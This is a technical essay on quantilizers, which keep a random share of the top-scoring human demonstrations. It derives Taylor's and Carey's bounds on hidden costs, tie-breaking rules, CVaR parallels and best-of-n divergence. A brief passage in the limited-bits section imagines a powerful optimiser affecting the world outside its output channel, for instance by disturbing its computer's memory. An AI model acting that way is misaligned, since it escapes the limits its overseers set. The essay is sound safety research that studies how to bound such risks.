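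A team that distrusts the very top of the ranking might prefer to keep the attempts between the 85th and 95th percentiles. This band also contains a tenth of P, so it has the same density ratio of 10, the same KL divergence and the same limit on expected cost as the top tenth. If speeds are normal, its mean is 1.300 SD, against 1.755 for the top tenth. The team gives up 0.455 SD without getting a better guarantee, which makes sense only if it has reason to think that the fastest 5% are especially dangerous. That seems quite likely for attempts next to another person. A team that knows something about where the costs lie can do better than Taylor's result, which assumes no such knowledge.

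Picking one good but unexceptional attempt, say the one at the 95th percentile, and copying it every time has no useful guarantee, because the hidden cost could lie in exactly that attempt. Carey points out that with a continuum of actions, each single action has probability zero under the demonstrations, so any method that settles on one action can lose an unlimited amount. This includes methods that maximise a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations. A team that knew exactly how its scores went wrong could calculate the best percentile and always use it, but small mistakes in that knowledge can change the answer a great deal. Random selection from the top fraction doesn't require knowing how the scores go wrong.

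### Choosing q

A smaller q raises both the mean score and the limit on hidden cost. If the hidden cost averages k under P, and the team measures it in the same units as the score, the kept distribution is certain to achieve at least

$$\mathbb E_R[S]-\frac kq$$

on average, after subtracting the hidden cost. The best q makes this figure as large as possible.

At that q, the threshold score t equals the guaranteed performance. The guarantee is the P-weighted total score in A minus k, all divided by q, so it behaves like an average. Admitting more demonstrations raises it if they score above its current value and lowers it if they score below. The team can therefore maximize the guarantee by lowering the threshold until t equals the guarantee.

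For normal scores, measured in SD from the mean of P, this gives:

| Average hidden cost under P, k | Best fraction to keep | Guaranteed performance | Guarantee if the team copies the full pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 1% | 2.326 | −0.003 |
| 0.047 | 10% | 1.282 | −0.047 |
| 0.149 | 25% | 0.674 | −0.149 |
| 0.399 | 50% | 0 | −0.399 |
| 1.083 | 84% | −1 | −1.083 |

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 ends in a collision, and the team considers a collision as bad as losing 47 SD of speed. Then k = 0.047, and keeping the fastest tenth of the demonstrations gives the best guarantee. If a collision is as bad as losing 399 SD, the team should keep the fastest half.

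These figures assume that all the hidden cost falls inside A, which is pessimistic. If only a quarter of it does, keeping the fastest tenth at k = 0.047 gives 1.755 − 0.118 = 1.637 SD instead of 1.282. The calculation is most useful for warning against very small values of q. As q shrinks, k/q keeps growing, while the mean score of the kept demonstrations rises more and more slowly if scores are normally distributed.

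### When the hidden part can be good

The proof fails if the cost can be negative, because the discarded demonstrations may have contained benefits that lowered the average cost. For example, the slower operators may also check that the box is the right way up, which the team values but doesn't score.

Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to cover limited benefits of this kind. Let I be the implicit reward, which can now be positive but never exceeds some c ≥ 0, and let its average under P be at least −k. The quantity c − I is never negative, so it counts as a cost. Its average is at most c + k under P and therefore at most (c + k)/q under R. Rearranging gives

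$$\mathbb E_R[I]\;\ge\;c-\frac{c+k}{q}=-\frac kq-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

With c = 0, this is Taylor's bound. With q = 0.1, it becomes −10k − 9c, so a possible benefit weakens the guarantee almost as much as an equal amount of average harm.

In the worst case for k = 0.2 and c = 1, every discarded attempt has an implicit reward of 1 and every kept attempt has −11. The average under P is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.2, as required, and the average under R is −11. Without hidden benefits, the worst possible average under R would have been −2. The demonstrations look nearly harmless on average because large benefits in the discarded attempts offset large harms in the kept ones, and filtering removes those benefits.

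MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. (They also behave poorly when the agent has to choose repeatedly.) Many decisions have distant consequences that could be very good or very bad, and people choose without knowing which. Their choices may be acceptable on average, but that doesn't make c small.

As c grows, the guarantee disappears. Carey proves that if the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, every strategy other than exact imitation of the demonstrations can do arbitrarily badly. With the top-10% filter, if each discarded attempt has an implicit reward of M and each kept attempt has −9M, the average under P is zero for any M, but the average under R is −9M, which falls without limit as M grows. Copying the full pile still guarantees an average implicit reward of at least −k, by assumption.

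Carey also considers an implicit reward that can never fall below −c but has no upper limit. Every kept attempt could then have an implicit reward of −c, offset by large implicit rewards on the discarded attempts, so the filter guarantees only its mean score minus c. Copying the single highest-scoring attempt also loses at most c and starts from a higher score, so its guarantee is always better than the filter's. The only other candidate for the best guarantee is copying the full pile, which can lose k.

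Suppose the fastest of the 1,000 attempts is 3.24 SD above the mean, and k = 0.2. If c = 1, copying that attempt guarantees 2.24 SD, compared with 0.755 SD for copying the fastest tenth and −0.2 SD for copying all 1,000. If c = 5, the guarantees are −1.76, −3.245 and −0.2 SD, so copying all 1,000 is best. Keeping only the fastest tenth isn't the best option in either case.

| Limits on the implicit reward I | Guaranteed performance of the top-q filter | Strategy with the best guarantee |
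|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Mean score − k/q − (1 − q)c/q | The filter, with a suitable q |
| Never below −c, no upper limit | Mean score − c | The top attempt alone, or the full pile |
| No limits | None | The full pile |

Carey's argument for the middle row contains a small error. His theorem puts every strategy's guarantee at or below both the top action's guarantee and the full pile's, but his proof gives a weighted average of the two, which can exceed the smaller one. The average can't exceed the larger one, which is enough to support his conclusion that an intermediate filter is never the best choice.

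The first row with c = 0 fits a task where the unscored part consists of rules to obey and accidents to avoid, because no attempt can do better than obey every rule and avoid every accident. Of the three tasks in Carey's experiments, only a pinball game has an implicit reward of this form. A small c is hard to defend for open-ended work, where a demonstrator may do a great deal of good that nobody thought to measure.

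### The limited-bits objection

One critic argues that quantilizers are nothing new, because a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ performs about as well as a perfect optimiser that can only use strategies n bits long. The top 10% would then correspond to a strategy length of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, which is also the filter's KL divergence.

Both halves of the argument assume that the base distribution picks strategies at random. Random choice produces any particular n-bit strategy about once in 2ⁿ tries, up to a constant factor. The best n-bit strategy therefore makes up about 1/2ⁿ of the base distribution, and a quantilizer that keeps only the top 1/2ⁿ must do at least as well as that strategy. In the other direction, a pseudo-random generator can produce a long numbered list of strategies. About one in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 1/2ⁿ, so the first of these should have a number roughly n bits long. An optimiser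 can name that strategy with those bits plus a fixed number of bits for the generator, so it does at least as well as the quantilizer.

The critic adds that MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and found this unsatisfactory. If quantilizing amounts to the same restriction, it should fail for the same reasons.

The main reply is that a quantilizer's usefulness depends on its base distribution. Nearly all random motor commands make a robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer over random commands needs an extremely small q to do anything useful. If a useful strategy takes 1,000 bits, q has to be about 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a cost limit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the base cost is worthless. Suppose instead that people steer the robot with a joystick and manage to make coffee about half the time. A 25% quantilizer over their attempts does better than they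 do, and its expected cost is at most four times theirs. It is still equivalent to an optimiser with two bits of output, but it can only select among things a person might have done.

The equivalence also applies only to performance, not to harm. Random typing produces a given 20-bit program about once in a million tries, whether or not the program is harmful. People who avoid harmful programs produce them far less often, and a quantilizer multiplies this lower rate by at most 1/q. A two-bit optimiser that picks from four fresh human attempts each time has a similar limit, because it makes no program more than four times as likely.

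Two systems may produce the same outputs in different ways. A powerful optimiser searching for the best two bits might find ways to affect the world other than through its output, for instance by disturbing the memory of the computer it runs on. A program that only draws samples and ranks them may be less likely to do this.

The objection is therefore convincing against a quantilizer over random actions, where q has to be tiny and the base distribution has no record of safety. It is much weaker against a filter on human demonstrations, because a few bits of selection are enough to be useful and the base distribution already avoids most disasters.

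## Pass-or-fail and star-rated demonstrations: what ties do to the formula

The exact figure of log(1/q) requires a score without ties, but many scores have many ties. Suppose the workshop team stops timing its attempts and asks a reviewer to rate each one from one to five stars. Under P, 4% of attempts get five stars, 16% get four, and 80% get three or fewer. The team wants to keep the best 10%, but a cutoff at five stars keeps 4% and a cutoff at four stars keeps 20%, so no cutoff keeps 10%.

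The nominal fraction is the share the team sets the filter to keep, here 10%. The effective fraction is the share a cutoff actually keeps, here 4% or 20%. The two are equal when no scores tie.

Let t be the score at which the running total of probability, counted down from the best attempts, reaches q. Write q⁻ for the probability strictly above t, and q⁺ for the probability at t or above. In the example t is four stars, q⁻ is 0.04 and q⁺ is 0.20. After taking every five-star attempt, the team has room for another 0.06, but the four-star attempts amount to 0.16. It therefore has room for this share of them:

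$$\lambda=\frac{q-q^-}{q^+-q^-}=\frac{0.06}{0.16}=0.375$$

### Four rules for the tied attempts

Whether the team keeps every four-star attempt or drops every one, it keeps everything above some cutoff, so the derivation for untied scores still works with the effective fraction in place of q. The KL divergence is log(1/q⁺) = log 5, or 1.609 nats, if the team keeps them all, and log(1/q⁻) = log 25, or 3.219 nats, if it drops them all.

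To get exactly 10%, the team can keep a random share λ of the four-star attempts, chosen without regard to anything else about them. Five-star attempts then have a density ratio of 1/q = 10 and four-star attempts a ratio of λ/q = 3.75. Five-star attempts make up q⁻/q = 40% of the kept distribution and four-star attempts the other 60%. Averaging the log ratio over R gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)=\frac{q^-}{q}\log\frac1q+\frac{q-q^-}{q}\log\frac{\lambda}{q}=\log\frac1q-\frac{q-q^-}{q}\log\frac1\lambda$$

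With the numbers from the example, this is 2.303 − 0.6 × 0.981 = 1.714 nats.

The team can also reach 10% by sorting the four-star attempts in a fixed order, such as by file name, and keeping the first 37.5%. If each demonstration has negligible probability, the filter keeps or drops each one whole. Every kept demonstration then has a density ratio of 1/q, and the divergence is the full log(1/q), or 2.303 nats.

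| Treatment of the four-star attempts | Effective fraction | Mean stars | KL divergence (nats) | Largest rise in expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | 20% | 4.2 | 1.609 | 5 times |
| Drop all | 4% | 5.0 | 3.219 | 25 times |
| Keep a random 37.5% | 10% | 4.4 | 1.714 | 10 times |
| Keep the first 37.5% by file name | 10% | 4.4 | 2.303 | 10 times |

Dropping the ties is the treatment most likely to surprise a team. The team asked for the top 10% and expects hidden costs to rise at most tenfold, but the limit is now 25-fold. Typing `>` instead of `>=` in the code can raise the limit from a factor of 5 to a factor of 25.

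Random selection and file-name order both have a limit of 10, but the limit applies to different attempts. Random selection makes only the five-star attempts ten times as likely, and any harm that occurs only in four-star attempts rises to 3.75 times its original level. File-name order can make a four-star attempt ten times as likely too. So if the team is satisfied that its five-star attempts have no hidden harms, the limit falls to 3.75 with random selection but stays at 10 with file-name order.

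### What a file name selects

The two methods produce the same mix of stars, 40% five and 60% four, so the extra 0.589 nats of divergence from file-name order doesn't raise the average rating at all. The chain rule for KL divergence shows where it comes from. Random selection changes how often each rating occurs and leaves the attempts within a rating in their old proportions. Its whole divergence is therefore the divergence between the two mixes of stars:

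$$0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.04}+0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.16}=0.921+0.793=1.714$$

Any other distribution with this mix of stars has the same 1.714 nats of divergence, plus any divergence within the ratings. Breaking ties by file name adds 0.6 × log(1/0.375) = 0.589 nats within the four-star attempts, because it keeps only some of them, for reasons unrelated to their stars.

This also qualifies the result that the top-q filter has the highest mean score among all distributions with density ratios of at most 1/q. When scores tie at the cutoff, many distributions share that highest mean, because the mean is the same whichever four-star attempts fill the remaining 0.06. Of these distributions, the one that selects randomly among the tied attempts has the smallest KL divergence.

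The harm done by the order depends on what the file names encode. Suppose two operators, Ana and Tom, each made half of the four-star attempts, and each file name starts with the operator's name. Keeping the first 37.5% of these attempts then selects three quarters of Ana's and none of Tom's. Of the 0.589 nats, 0.6 × log 2 = 0.416 come from choosing Ana over Tom, and 0.6 × log(4/3) = 0.173 come from the order within Ana's files, perhaps by date. Her four-star attempts rise from 8% of P to 60% of R, a factor of 7.5, compared with 3.75 under random selection. If Ana, unlike Tom, likes to swing the arm across the second person's end of the bench, the learner picks up that habit because her name comes first alphabetically.

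Breaking ties by file name is harmless if the names are random characters. The learner sees only the recordings, and the distribution of kept recordings is the same as under random selection, with a divergence of 1.714 nats. But names built from dates, operators or machine numbers usually carry information about the attempt.

The team might also break ties by something it cares about, such as speed. If speeds among four-star attempts are normally distributed, the kept four-star attempts are on average 1.01 SD faster than four-star attempts in general. The divergence is again 2.303 nats, but the extra 0.589 nats now come with faster work. That may well be worthwhile, though all the earlier worries about selecting for speed apply again.

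### Pass or fail

A pass-or-fail score has only two levels, so ties are unavoidable. Suppose for now that 30% of attempts pass on every task.

| Treatment of the ties | Kept at q = 0.1 | KL at q = 0.1 (nats) | Kept at q = 0.5 | KL at q = 0.5 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all | All passes | 1.204 | The whole pile | 0 |
| Drop all | Nothing | Undefined | All passes | 1.204 |
| Keep a random share | A third of the passes | 1.204 | All passes and 2/7 of the failures | 0.192 |
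| Keep a share by file name | A third of the passes | 2.303 | All passes and 2/7 of the failures | 0.693 |

At q = 0.1, only some of the passes are kept. No attempt scores higher than a pass, so q⁻ is zero, λ is one third, and the formula for a random share gives log 10 − log 3 = log(10/3), or 1.204 nats. Keeping every pass gives the same divergence, because a random third of the passes has the same distribution as all of them. In both cases the density ratio is 1/0.3 = 3.33 for every pass, so hidden costs rise at most 3.33 times, well below the tenfold limit that would apply at q = 0.1 without ties.

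Once q is below the pass rate, making it smaller changes nothing except the number of recordings. A random selection labelled "top 1%" still has a divergence of 1.204 nats. The same selection by file name has 4.605 nats, of which 3.401 come from the names. (Drawing n attempts and keeping the best one behaves differently with two outcomes, because a batch may contain no pass.)

At q = 0.5 the cut runs through the failures. The team keeps all the passes and needs another 20% of P from the 70% that failed, so λ is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286. Passes become twice as likely and failures 0.571 times as likely:

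$$0.6\log2+0.4\log0.571=0.416-0.224=0.192$$

The divergence is small, but 40% of what the learner copies is failed attempts. A team that asks for "the better half" of a set of demonstrations with a 30% pass rate probably wants only the passes. It can get them by dropping the failures tied at the cutoff, which raises the divergence to 1.204 nats.

Ties like these can arise even when nobody labels the score pass or fail. In *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Light, Liu and Hu (2024) filtered recordings of trained game-playing agents by setting a threshold b on the return, the total reward in an episode. They chose b so that x% of the data remained. In the game Jumper, the trained agent's return averaged 8.79 with a standard deviation of 3.26. A return that is 10 in 87.9% of episodes and 0 in the rest has the same mean and standard deviation.

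If Jumper's returns do tie in this way, no threshold b keeps 10%, 25% or 40% of the 100 recorded episodes. Each threshold keeps about 88 of them, all 100 or none. Yet the filtered datasets for those three percentages contain 392, 919 and 1,337 samples out of 4,837, so something besides the return must have decided between tied episodes. The threshold in the definition doesn't determine how that was done. The "top 10%" dataset is about log(1/0.879) = 0.129 nats from the original distribution if ties were broken at random, but could be as far as 2.303 nats from it if they were broken by a fixed order that carries information about the episodes.

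### One action on both sides of the cut

Breaking ties by file name gives the full log(1/q) only when each demonstration has negligible probability. This assumption is reasonable for long recordings, which almost never repeat, but not for an agent that chooses from a short list of actions, such as a robot's grips. Suppose the pinch grip makes up 4% of P and scores five stars, the side grip makes up 10% and the top grip 6%, both with four stars, and all other grips score three stars or fewer. If q = 0.1 and the side grip ranks above the top grip, including the side grip raises the cumulative probability from 4% to 14%, so the 10% cutoff falls within the side grip's share.

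Carey's definition of the quantilizer covers this situation. Every action above the cut gets its old probability divided by q, the action at the cut gets the remaining probability, and all lower actions get zero. The pinch grip gets 0.04/0.1 = 0.4 and the side grip gets the remaining 0.6, which is six times its old probability. In a footnote, Carey adds that tied actions may be put in any order, and attributes this to Taylor.

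The choice of order doesn't affect the mean score, but it does affect the divergence:

| Treatment of the two four-star grips | Side grip under R | Top grip under R | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side grip ranked first | 0.6 | 0 | 1.996 |
| Top grip ranked first | 0 | 0.6 | 2.303 |
| Shared in proportion to P | 0.375 | 0.225 | 1.714 |

If the top grip comes first, the running total of probability goes from 4% to exactly 10%, so the cut falls between two actions and the divergence is the full log 10. If the side grip comes first, the filter keeps only 60% of that grip's probability, which lowers the divergence by 0.6 × log(1/0.6) = 0.307 nats.

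Carey defines the action at the cut as the one whose score equals the threshold, which is ambiguous when actions tie, as the two four-star grips do. Suppose the side grip ranks first and someone takes the top grip as the action at the cut. The pinch and side grips then get 0.4 and 1.0, which leaves −0.4 for the top grip. The definition works if the action at the cut is the one at which the running total reaches q.

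Read that way, no action ever becomes more than 1/q times as likely, and Carey proves it in a couple of lines. For actions above the cut, the ratio is exactly 1/q. The action at the cut, a*, and everything above it have a total probability of at least q under P. Dividing by q and moving the actions above the cut to the other side gives

$$\frac{P(a^*)}{q}\;\ge\;1-\sum_{a\text{ above the cut}}\frac{P(a)}{q}=R(a^*)$$

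The argument extends to every filter that keeps demonstrations with some probability. Let φ(x), between 0 and 1, be the probability that the filter keeps x, and let the average of φ under P be q. Then

$$R(x)=\frac{\varphi(x)\,P(x)}{q},\qquad \frac{R(x)}{P(x)}=\frac{\varphi(x)}{q}\le\frac1q$$

Because the density ratio stays within 1/q, Taylor's limit on expected cost still holds, whatever the ties and however the filter splits them. The KL divergence becomes

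$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)=\log\frac1q-\mathbb E_R\!\left[\log\frac1{\varphi(x)}\right]$$

The subtracted term is zero only if φ is 1 for everything the filter keeps. Any splitting makes the divergence smaller than log(1/q), and it can fall to zero. For example, a team that keeps a random tenth of its demonstrations has φ(x) = 0.1 throughout, so R equals P, and the tenfold limit still holds but is useless.

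With ties, the KL divergence no longer determines the limit on how much hidden costs can rise. Keeping a random share of the four-star attempts gives a KL divergence of 1.714, and e^1.714 is about 5.6, but a cost that occurs only in five-star attempts rises tenfold. The max-divergence, which is the log of the largest density ratio, is still log 10. Anyone who reports a KL divergence for tied scores should also report the largest density ratio.

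### Randomized hypothesis tests

Statisticians have long faced this problem in hypothesis testing. A test rejects a null hypothesis when a statistic is high enough, and the test's size is the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true. If the null distribution is P, the statistic is the score, and the size is q, then the kept set is the set of outcomes that lead to rejection. With discrete data, often no cutoff gives exactly the desired size.

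The standard solution is a randomized test, φ. As defined in *FRCI* (Felix, Garcia and Sousa, 2026), a paper on the statistics package of that name, φ always rejects above a cutoff C, never rejects below it, and rejects at C with a probability chosen to make the size exact. *Canonical Noise Distributions and Private Hypothesis Tests* (2021) also describes randomization in the classical theory as a way to reach a specified size.

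*Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (Habiger and Rudra, 2026) gives an example with five coin tosses. The null hypothesis is a fair coin, and the alternative is a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Rejecting only on five heads gives a size of 0.03125, and rejecting on four or more gives 0.1875, so no cutoff gives the target size of 0.1. One solution is to always reject on five heads and reject on four with probability 0.44. The other ranks the five sequences with four heads, then always rejects on the first two, rejects on the third with probability 0.2, and never rejects on the last two.

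Both tests have size exactly 0.1 and detect the biased coin with probability 0.5079. As filters with q = 0.1, they have different divergences from the fair coin. Treating all the four-head sequences alike gives 1.738 nats, while ordering them gives 2.202 nats. The second figure is close to the full 2.303, and the one sequence at the cut accounts for the difference.

Habiger and Rudra favour the ordered version because random draws add variation unrelated to the data, which matters when a later method combines many p-values (a p-value is the smallest size at which the test would reject). Ordering the sequences loses nothing, because all five sequences with four heads are equally likely under either hypothesis. But two demonstrations with four stars each may be very different in ways the reviewer didn't rate. A fixed order can then systematically favour the worse kind, so the random share seems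 the better default for filtering demonstrations.

Felix and colleagues write that people rarely use randomized confidence intervals in practice because they find them unintuitive and cumbersome. They describe Geyer and Meeden's proposal to report the probability itself instead of making a random draw. A team training a learner can do much the same by giving every five-star recording a weight of 1 and every four-star recording a weight of 0.375. In a pile with 40 five-star and 160 four-star recordings, the weights add up to 100, the same total as if the team had kept all 40 five-star recordings and drawn 60 of the 160 four-star ones at random. The target distribution is still R, with the same divergence of 1.714 nats, but the learner trains on all 160 four-star recordings, and no unlucky draw can overrepresent one operator.

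### Splitting the tie in finance

Banks and investors use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases. If losses are treated as scores, with larger losses scoring higher, CVaR is the mean score of the cases a top-5% filter keeps. In models built from a finite list of scenarios, the 5% cutoff often falls partway through a group of cases with the same loss.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, compare three averages for this case. The first covers all losses at or above the threshold, which corresponds to keeping every tie. The second covers only losses above the threshold, which corresponds to dropping every tie. The third, their definition of CVaR, includes only as much of the lump at the threshold as is needed to fill the worst 5%, which they call splitting the atom. To define it, they take the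 part of the distribution function between the chosen level and 1 and stretch it to run from 0 to 1.

They prove that when the threshold falls within a group of tied losses and larger losses are also possible, CVaR lies strictly between the average at or above the threshold and the average strictly above it. For the star ratings, 4.4 lies between 4.2 and 5.0. They also prove that CVaR is a weighted average of the threshold and the average strictly above it. For the stars the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. If the largest possible loss is more probable than the tail, CVaR equals that loss, and the average strictly above the threshold doesn't exist. This happens with a pass-or-fail filter when q is below the pass rate.

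The split is preferable because CVaR is coherent in the financial sense, which means, among other things, that the risk of two positions together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. The other two averages can violate this when the loss distribution has jumps. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, make the same observation about the various definitions of expected shortfall, a closely related measure. Most of them agree for continuous losses, but they can differ when the distribution has jumps, and some lose coherence.

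A bank holds two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100, and looks at the worst 5% of cases.

| Measure | One loan | Sum of the two separate figures | Both loans together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at or above the threshold | 4 | 8 | 102.0 |
| CVaR, with the tie split | 80 | 160 | 103.2 |

For a single loan, the worst 5% of cases includes some without any loss, so the threshold is zero. An average over cases "at or above the threshold" then includes every case, which makes the loan look almost safe. For both loans together, some loss occurs in 7.84% of cases, so the threshold rises to 100. With a 4% pass rate and q = 0.05, the top 5% of demonstrations includes some failures, so a filter that keeps every tie keeps all the demonstrations, just as the average for the single loan includes every case.

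Rockafellar and Uryasev also give a formula for the split average that never mentions ties. For a score S, it is

$$\min_c\left\{c+\frac1q\,\mathbb E_P\big[\max(S-c,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

For the star ratings, c = 3 gives 5.4, c = 5 gives 5.0, and c = 4 gives the minimum, 4 + 0.04/0.1 = 4.4. A team can therefore calculate the mean score of its kept distribution without deciding which tied attempts to keep. The formula doesn't hold for the other two averages.

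### How the divergence changes with q

CVaR also changes continuously as the size of the tail changes, which Rockafellar and Uryasev count as a further advantage over measures that jump. The divergence of a filter behaves in the same way. These are the figures in nats for the star ratings:

| Nominal fraction, q | Keep every tie | Drop every tie | Random share | File-name order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
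| 0.05 | 1.609 | 3.219 | 2.441 | 2.996 |
| 0.10 | 1.609 | 3.219 | 1.714 | 2.303 |
| 0.15 | 1.609 | 3.219 | 1.622 | 1.897 |

A team that keeps every demonstration tied at the cutoff keeps the same set for every q above 4% and up to 20%, with a divergence of 1.609 nats. At exactly 4%, the divergence jumps to 3.219 nats. If the team instead keeps a random share of the tied demonstrations, the divergence changes smoothly between these two values as q varies.

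If q is exactly 0.04 or 0.20, the cut falls between two ratings and the team has no ties to split. Whether it should choose one of these values depends on the average hidden cost under P, written k as before but now measured in stars. Let μ be the mean score strictly above the tie. With some attempts above the tie and q anywhere between q⁻ and q⁺, the guaranteed performance of a random share, its mean score minus k/q, is

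$$t+\frac{q^-(\mu-t)-k}{q}$$

The numerator doesn't depend on q, so within a tie the guarantee either keeps rising or keeps falling as q grows, and its best value is always at one end. For the star ratings, the numerator is 0.04 − k. If the average hidden cost k is below 0.04 stars, the team does best to keep only the five-star attempts. If it is above 0.04, keeping all the four-star attempts is better than keeping some of them. At k = 0.04, every choice guarantees exactly four stars.

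A team that can choose q therefore never needs to split a tie to get this guarantee. It does need to split ties when someone else has set the limit, for instance with a safety rule that no hidden cost may rise more than tenfold. Keeping only the five-star attempts would break that rule. Keeping all the four-star attempts as well would use only half of the permitted rise and give a mean of 4.2 stars. Adding a random 37.5% of the four-star attempts instead would raise the mean to 4.4 and stay within the limit.

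## The best k of N recorded demonstrations

The cutoff so far has been a fixed score, chosen so that a share q of P lies above it. A real team doesn't know that score. The workshop team sorts its N = 1,000 recordings by speed and keeps the best k = 100, so the 100th-fastest recording sets the cutoff. (From here on, k is a number of recordings, not a hidden cost.) With another 1,000 attempts, the cutoff would be slightly different.

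As before, the kept recordings' divergence from the batch is exactly log(N/k), or log 10 = 2.303 nats. Their divergence from the population, P, is smaller because the cutoff varies from batch to batch.

For the second measurement, the team draws N attempts from P, keeps the best k, and picks one of those at random. In this section, R is the distribution of that pick over all the batches the team might have recorded. Long recordings almost never repeat, so P gives each of the 100 kept files a negligible probability, and a distribution over those files alone would have infinite divergence from P.

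### How likely an attempt is to survive

Take an attempt x, and let v be the share of the population that scores higher. The best possible attempt has v = 0 and the worst has v = 1. If x is in the batch and no scores tie, the filter keeps it when at most k − 1 of the other N − 1 recordings score higher. Each of them does so with probability v, independently of the rest, so their number follows a binomial distribution. The attempt x can be in any of N places in the batch, and a random pick from the kept set selects it with probability 1/k. Therefore

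$$\frac{R(x)}{P(x)}=\frac Nk\,\Pr\big[\mathrm{Binomial}(N-1,\,v)\le k-1\big]$$

A probability is at most one, so the density ratio is at most N/k, and it equals N/k only at v = 0. Taylor's limit on expected cost requires only an upper bound on this ratio, so it still holds with N/k in place of 1/q. The max-divergence, which is the log of the largest ratio, is log(N/k), the same as for an exact cut.

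With the best of 10, an attempt that a fraction v of the population beats becomes 10(1 − v)⁹ times as likely. This ratio is 10 at the very top, 3.87 for an attempt that 10% of the population beats, and about 1/50 for a median attempt. Attempts in the top 22.6% gain probability and all others lose it. As the batch grows with k/N fixed at 1/10, the ratio falls more steeply near the cutoff and approaches that of an exact cut, which is 10 for the top 10% of attempts and zero for the rest.

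The limit on expected cost now holds for the average over batches, not for each batch. Given the 101st-fastest recording, the 100 faster ones are independent draws from the part of P that is faster than it. If that part is only 8% of P, the density ratio for this batch is 12.5, not 10. About one batch in a hundred has a cutoff at least that strict.

Chance matters more for rare harms. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 under P ends in a collision, and these attempts are always the fastest. A batch of 1,000 then contains one collision on average. The filter keeps the collisions, so the average collision rate in the kept set is 1 in 100, which is within the limit. But about 8% of batches contain three or more collisions, and in those batches the rate in the kept set is at least 3 in 100.

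The limit relative to the batch has no such exceptions. For any 1,000 recordings, the average cost over the kept 100 is at most ten times the average over all 1,000. So a team that can count the collisions in its recordings should use the batch limit for that batch. The population limit is for predicting what the procedure will do before anyone has recorded anything.

### Keeping a single winner

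Best-of-n is the case k = 1, with n in place of N. Let u = 1 − v be the share of the population that scores lower than x. Under P, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and under R its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log u\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

because the last integral equals −1/n. For n = 10 this is 2.303 − 0.9 = 1.403 nats. For large n, best-of-n has a divergence about one nat lower than that of an exact cut that keeps the top 1/n.

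This formula is common in work on language models, where a developer draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives it from the same density, along with a win rate of n/(n + 1), the chance that a draw from R beats a fresh draw from P. The draw from R is the best of n draws, and it wins unless the fresh draw is the best of all n + 1, which has probability 1/(n + 1).

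Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, compare best-of-n with drawing responses until one reaches a fixed score. If a response drawn from P reaches that score with probability w, the accepted response follows P conditioned on reaching it, which is the same distribution a top-w filter gives. They get a KL divergence of log(1/w), a win rate of 1 − w/2 and an average of 1/w draws.

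| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Largest density ratio | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.403 | 0.909 | 10 | 10 |
| Fixed score, top 24.6% | 1.403 | 0.877 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Fixed score, top 10% | 2.303 | 0.950 | 10 | 10 |
| Best of 26 | 2.297 | 0.963 | 26 | 26 |

At the same KL divergence, best-of-n wins more often than the fixed score, but with the same number of draws it wins less often. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-n makes better use of divergence and the fixed score makes better use of computing. They don't compare hidden costs, on which the fixed score does much better at equal divergence because its largest density ratio is 10, compared with 26 for best-of-26.

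The same pattern appears in the mean score. If scores are normal, the best of 10 averages 1.539 SD above the mean of P, and the smallest divergence that achieves this gain is 1.539²/2 = 1.184 nats. Best-of-10 is 0.219 nats above that minimum, while the exact top-10% cut is 0.763 nats above the minimum for its own gain. Best-of-10 comes closer because its density ratio rises gradually, as it does under exponential reweighting, instead of jumping at a threshold.

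A team that uses a fixed score may not know w, but Beirami and colleagues show how to estimate the divergence from the number of draws alone. If the first acceptance comes on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals log(1/w) on average. For example, acceptance on the fourth draw gives an estimate of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83 nats. A single estimate is very noisy, so the team would average many.

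### Keeping k out of N

For general k, write G(v) for the binomial probability in the density ratio. Averaging the log of the ratio over R gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)=\log\frac Nk-\frac Nk\int_0^1 G(v)\log\frac1{G(v)}\,dv$$

The subtracted term is how much smaller the population divergence is than the batch divergence. Its integrand is close to zero where the filter is almost certain to keep an attempt (G near 1) or drop it (G near 0), so nearly all of the difference comes from attempts close to the cutoff.

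A normal approximation gives its size. Let q = k/N, and measure the distance from the cutoff in units that match the binomial's spread:

$$v=q+z\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

When k and N − k are both large, G(v) is then close to Φ(−z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Changing the variable from v to z multiplies the integral by √(q(1 − q)/N), and together with the factor N/k in front this makes √((1 − q)/k). What remains is a pure number:

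$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\Phi(z)\log\frac1{\Phi(z)}\,dz\approx0.90$$

So, approximately,

$$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,P)\approx\log\frac Nk-0.90\sqrt{\frac{1-k/N}{k}}$$

| Filter | KL from the batch (nats) | KL from the population (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 of 10 | 2.303 | 1.403 (exact) |
| Best 10 of 100 | 2.303 | 2.03 (approximate) |
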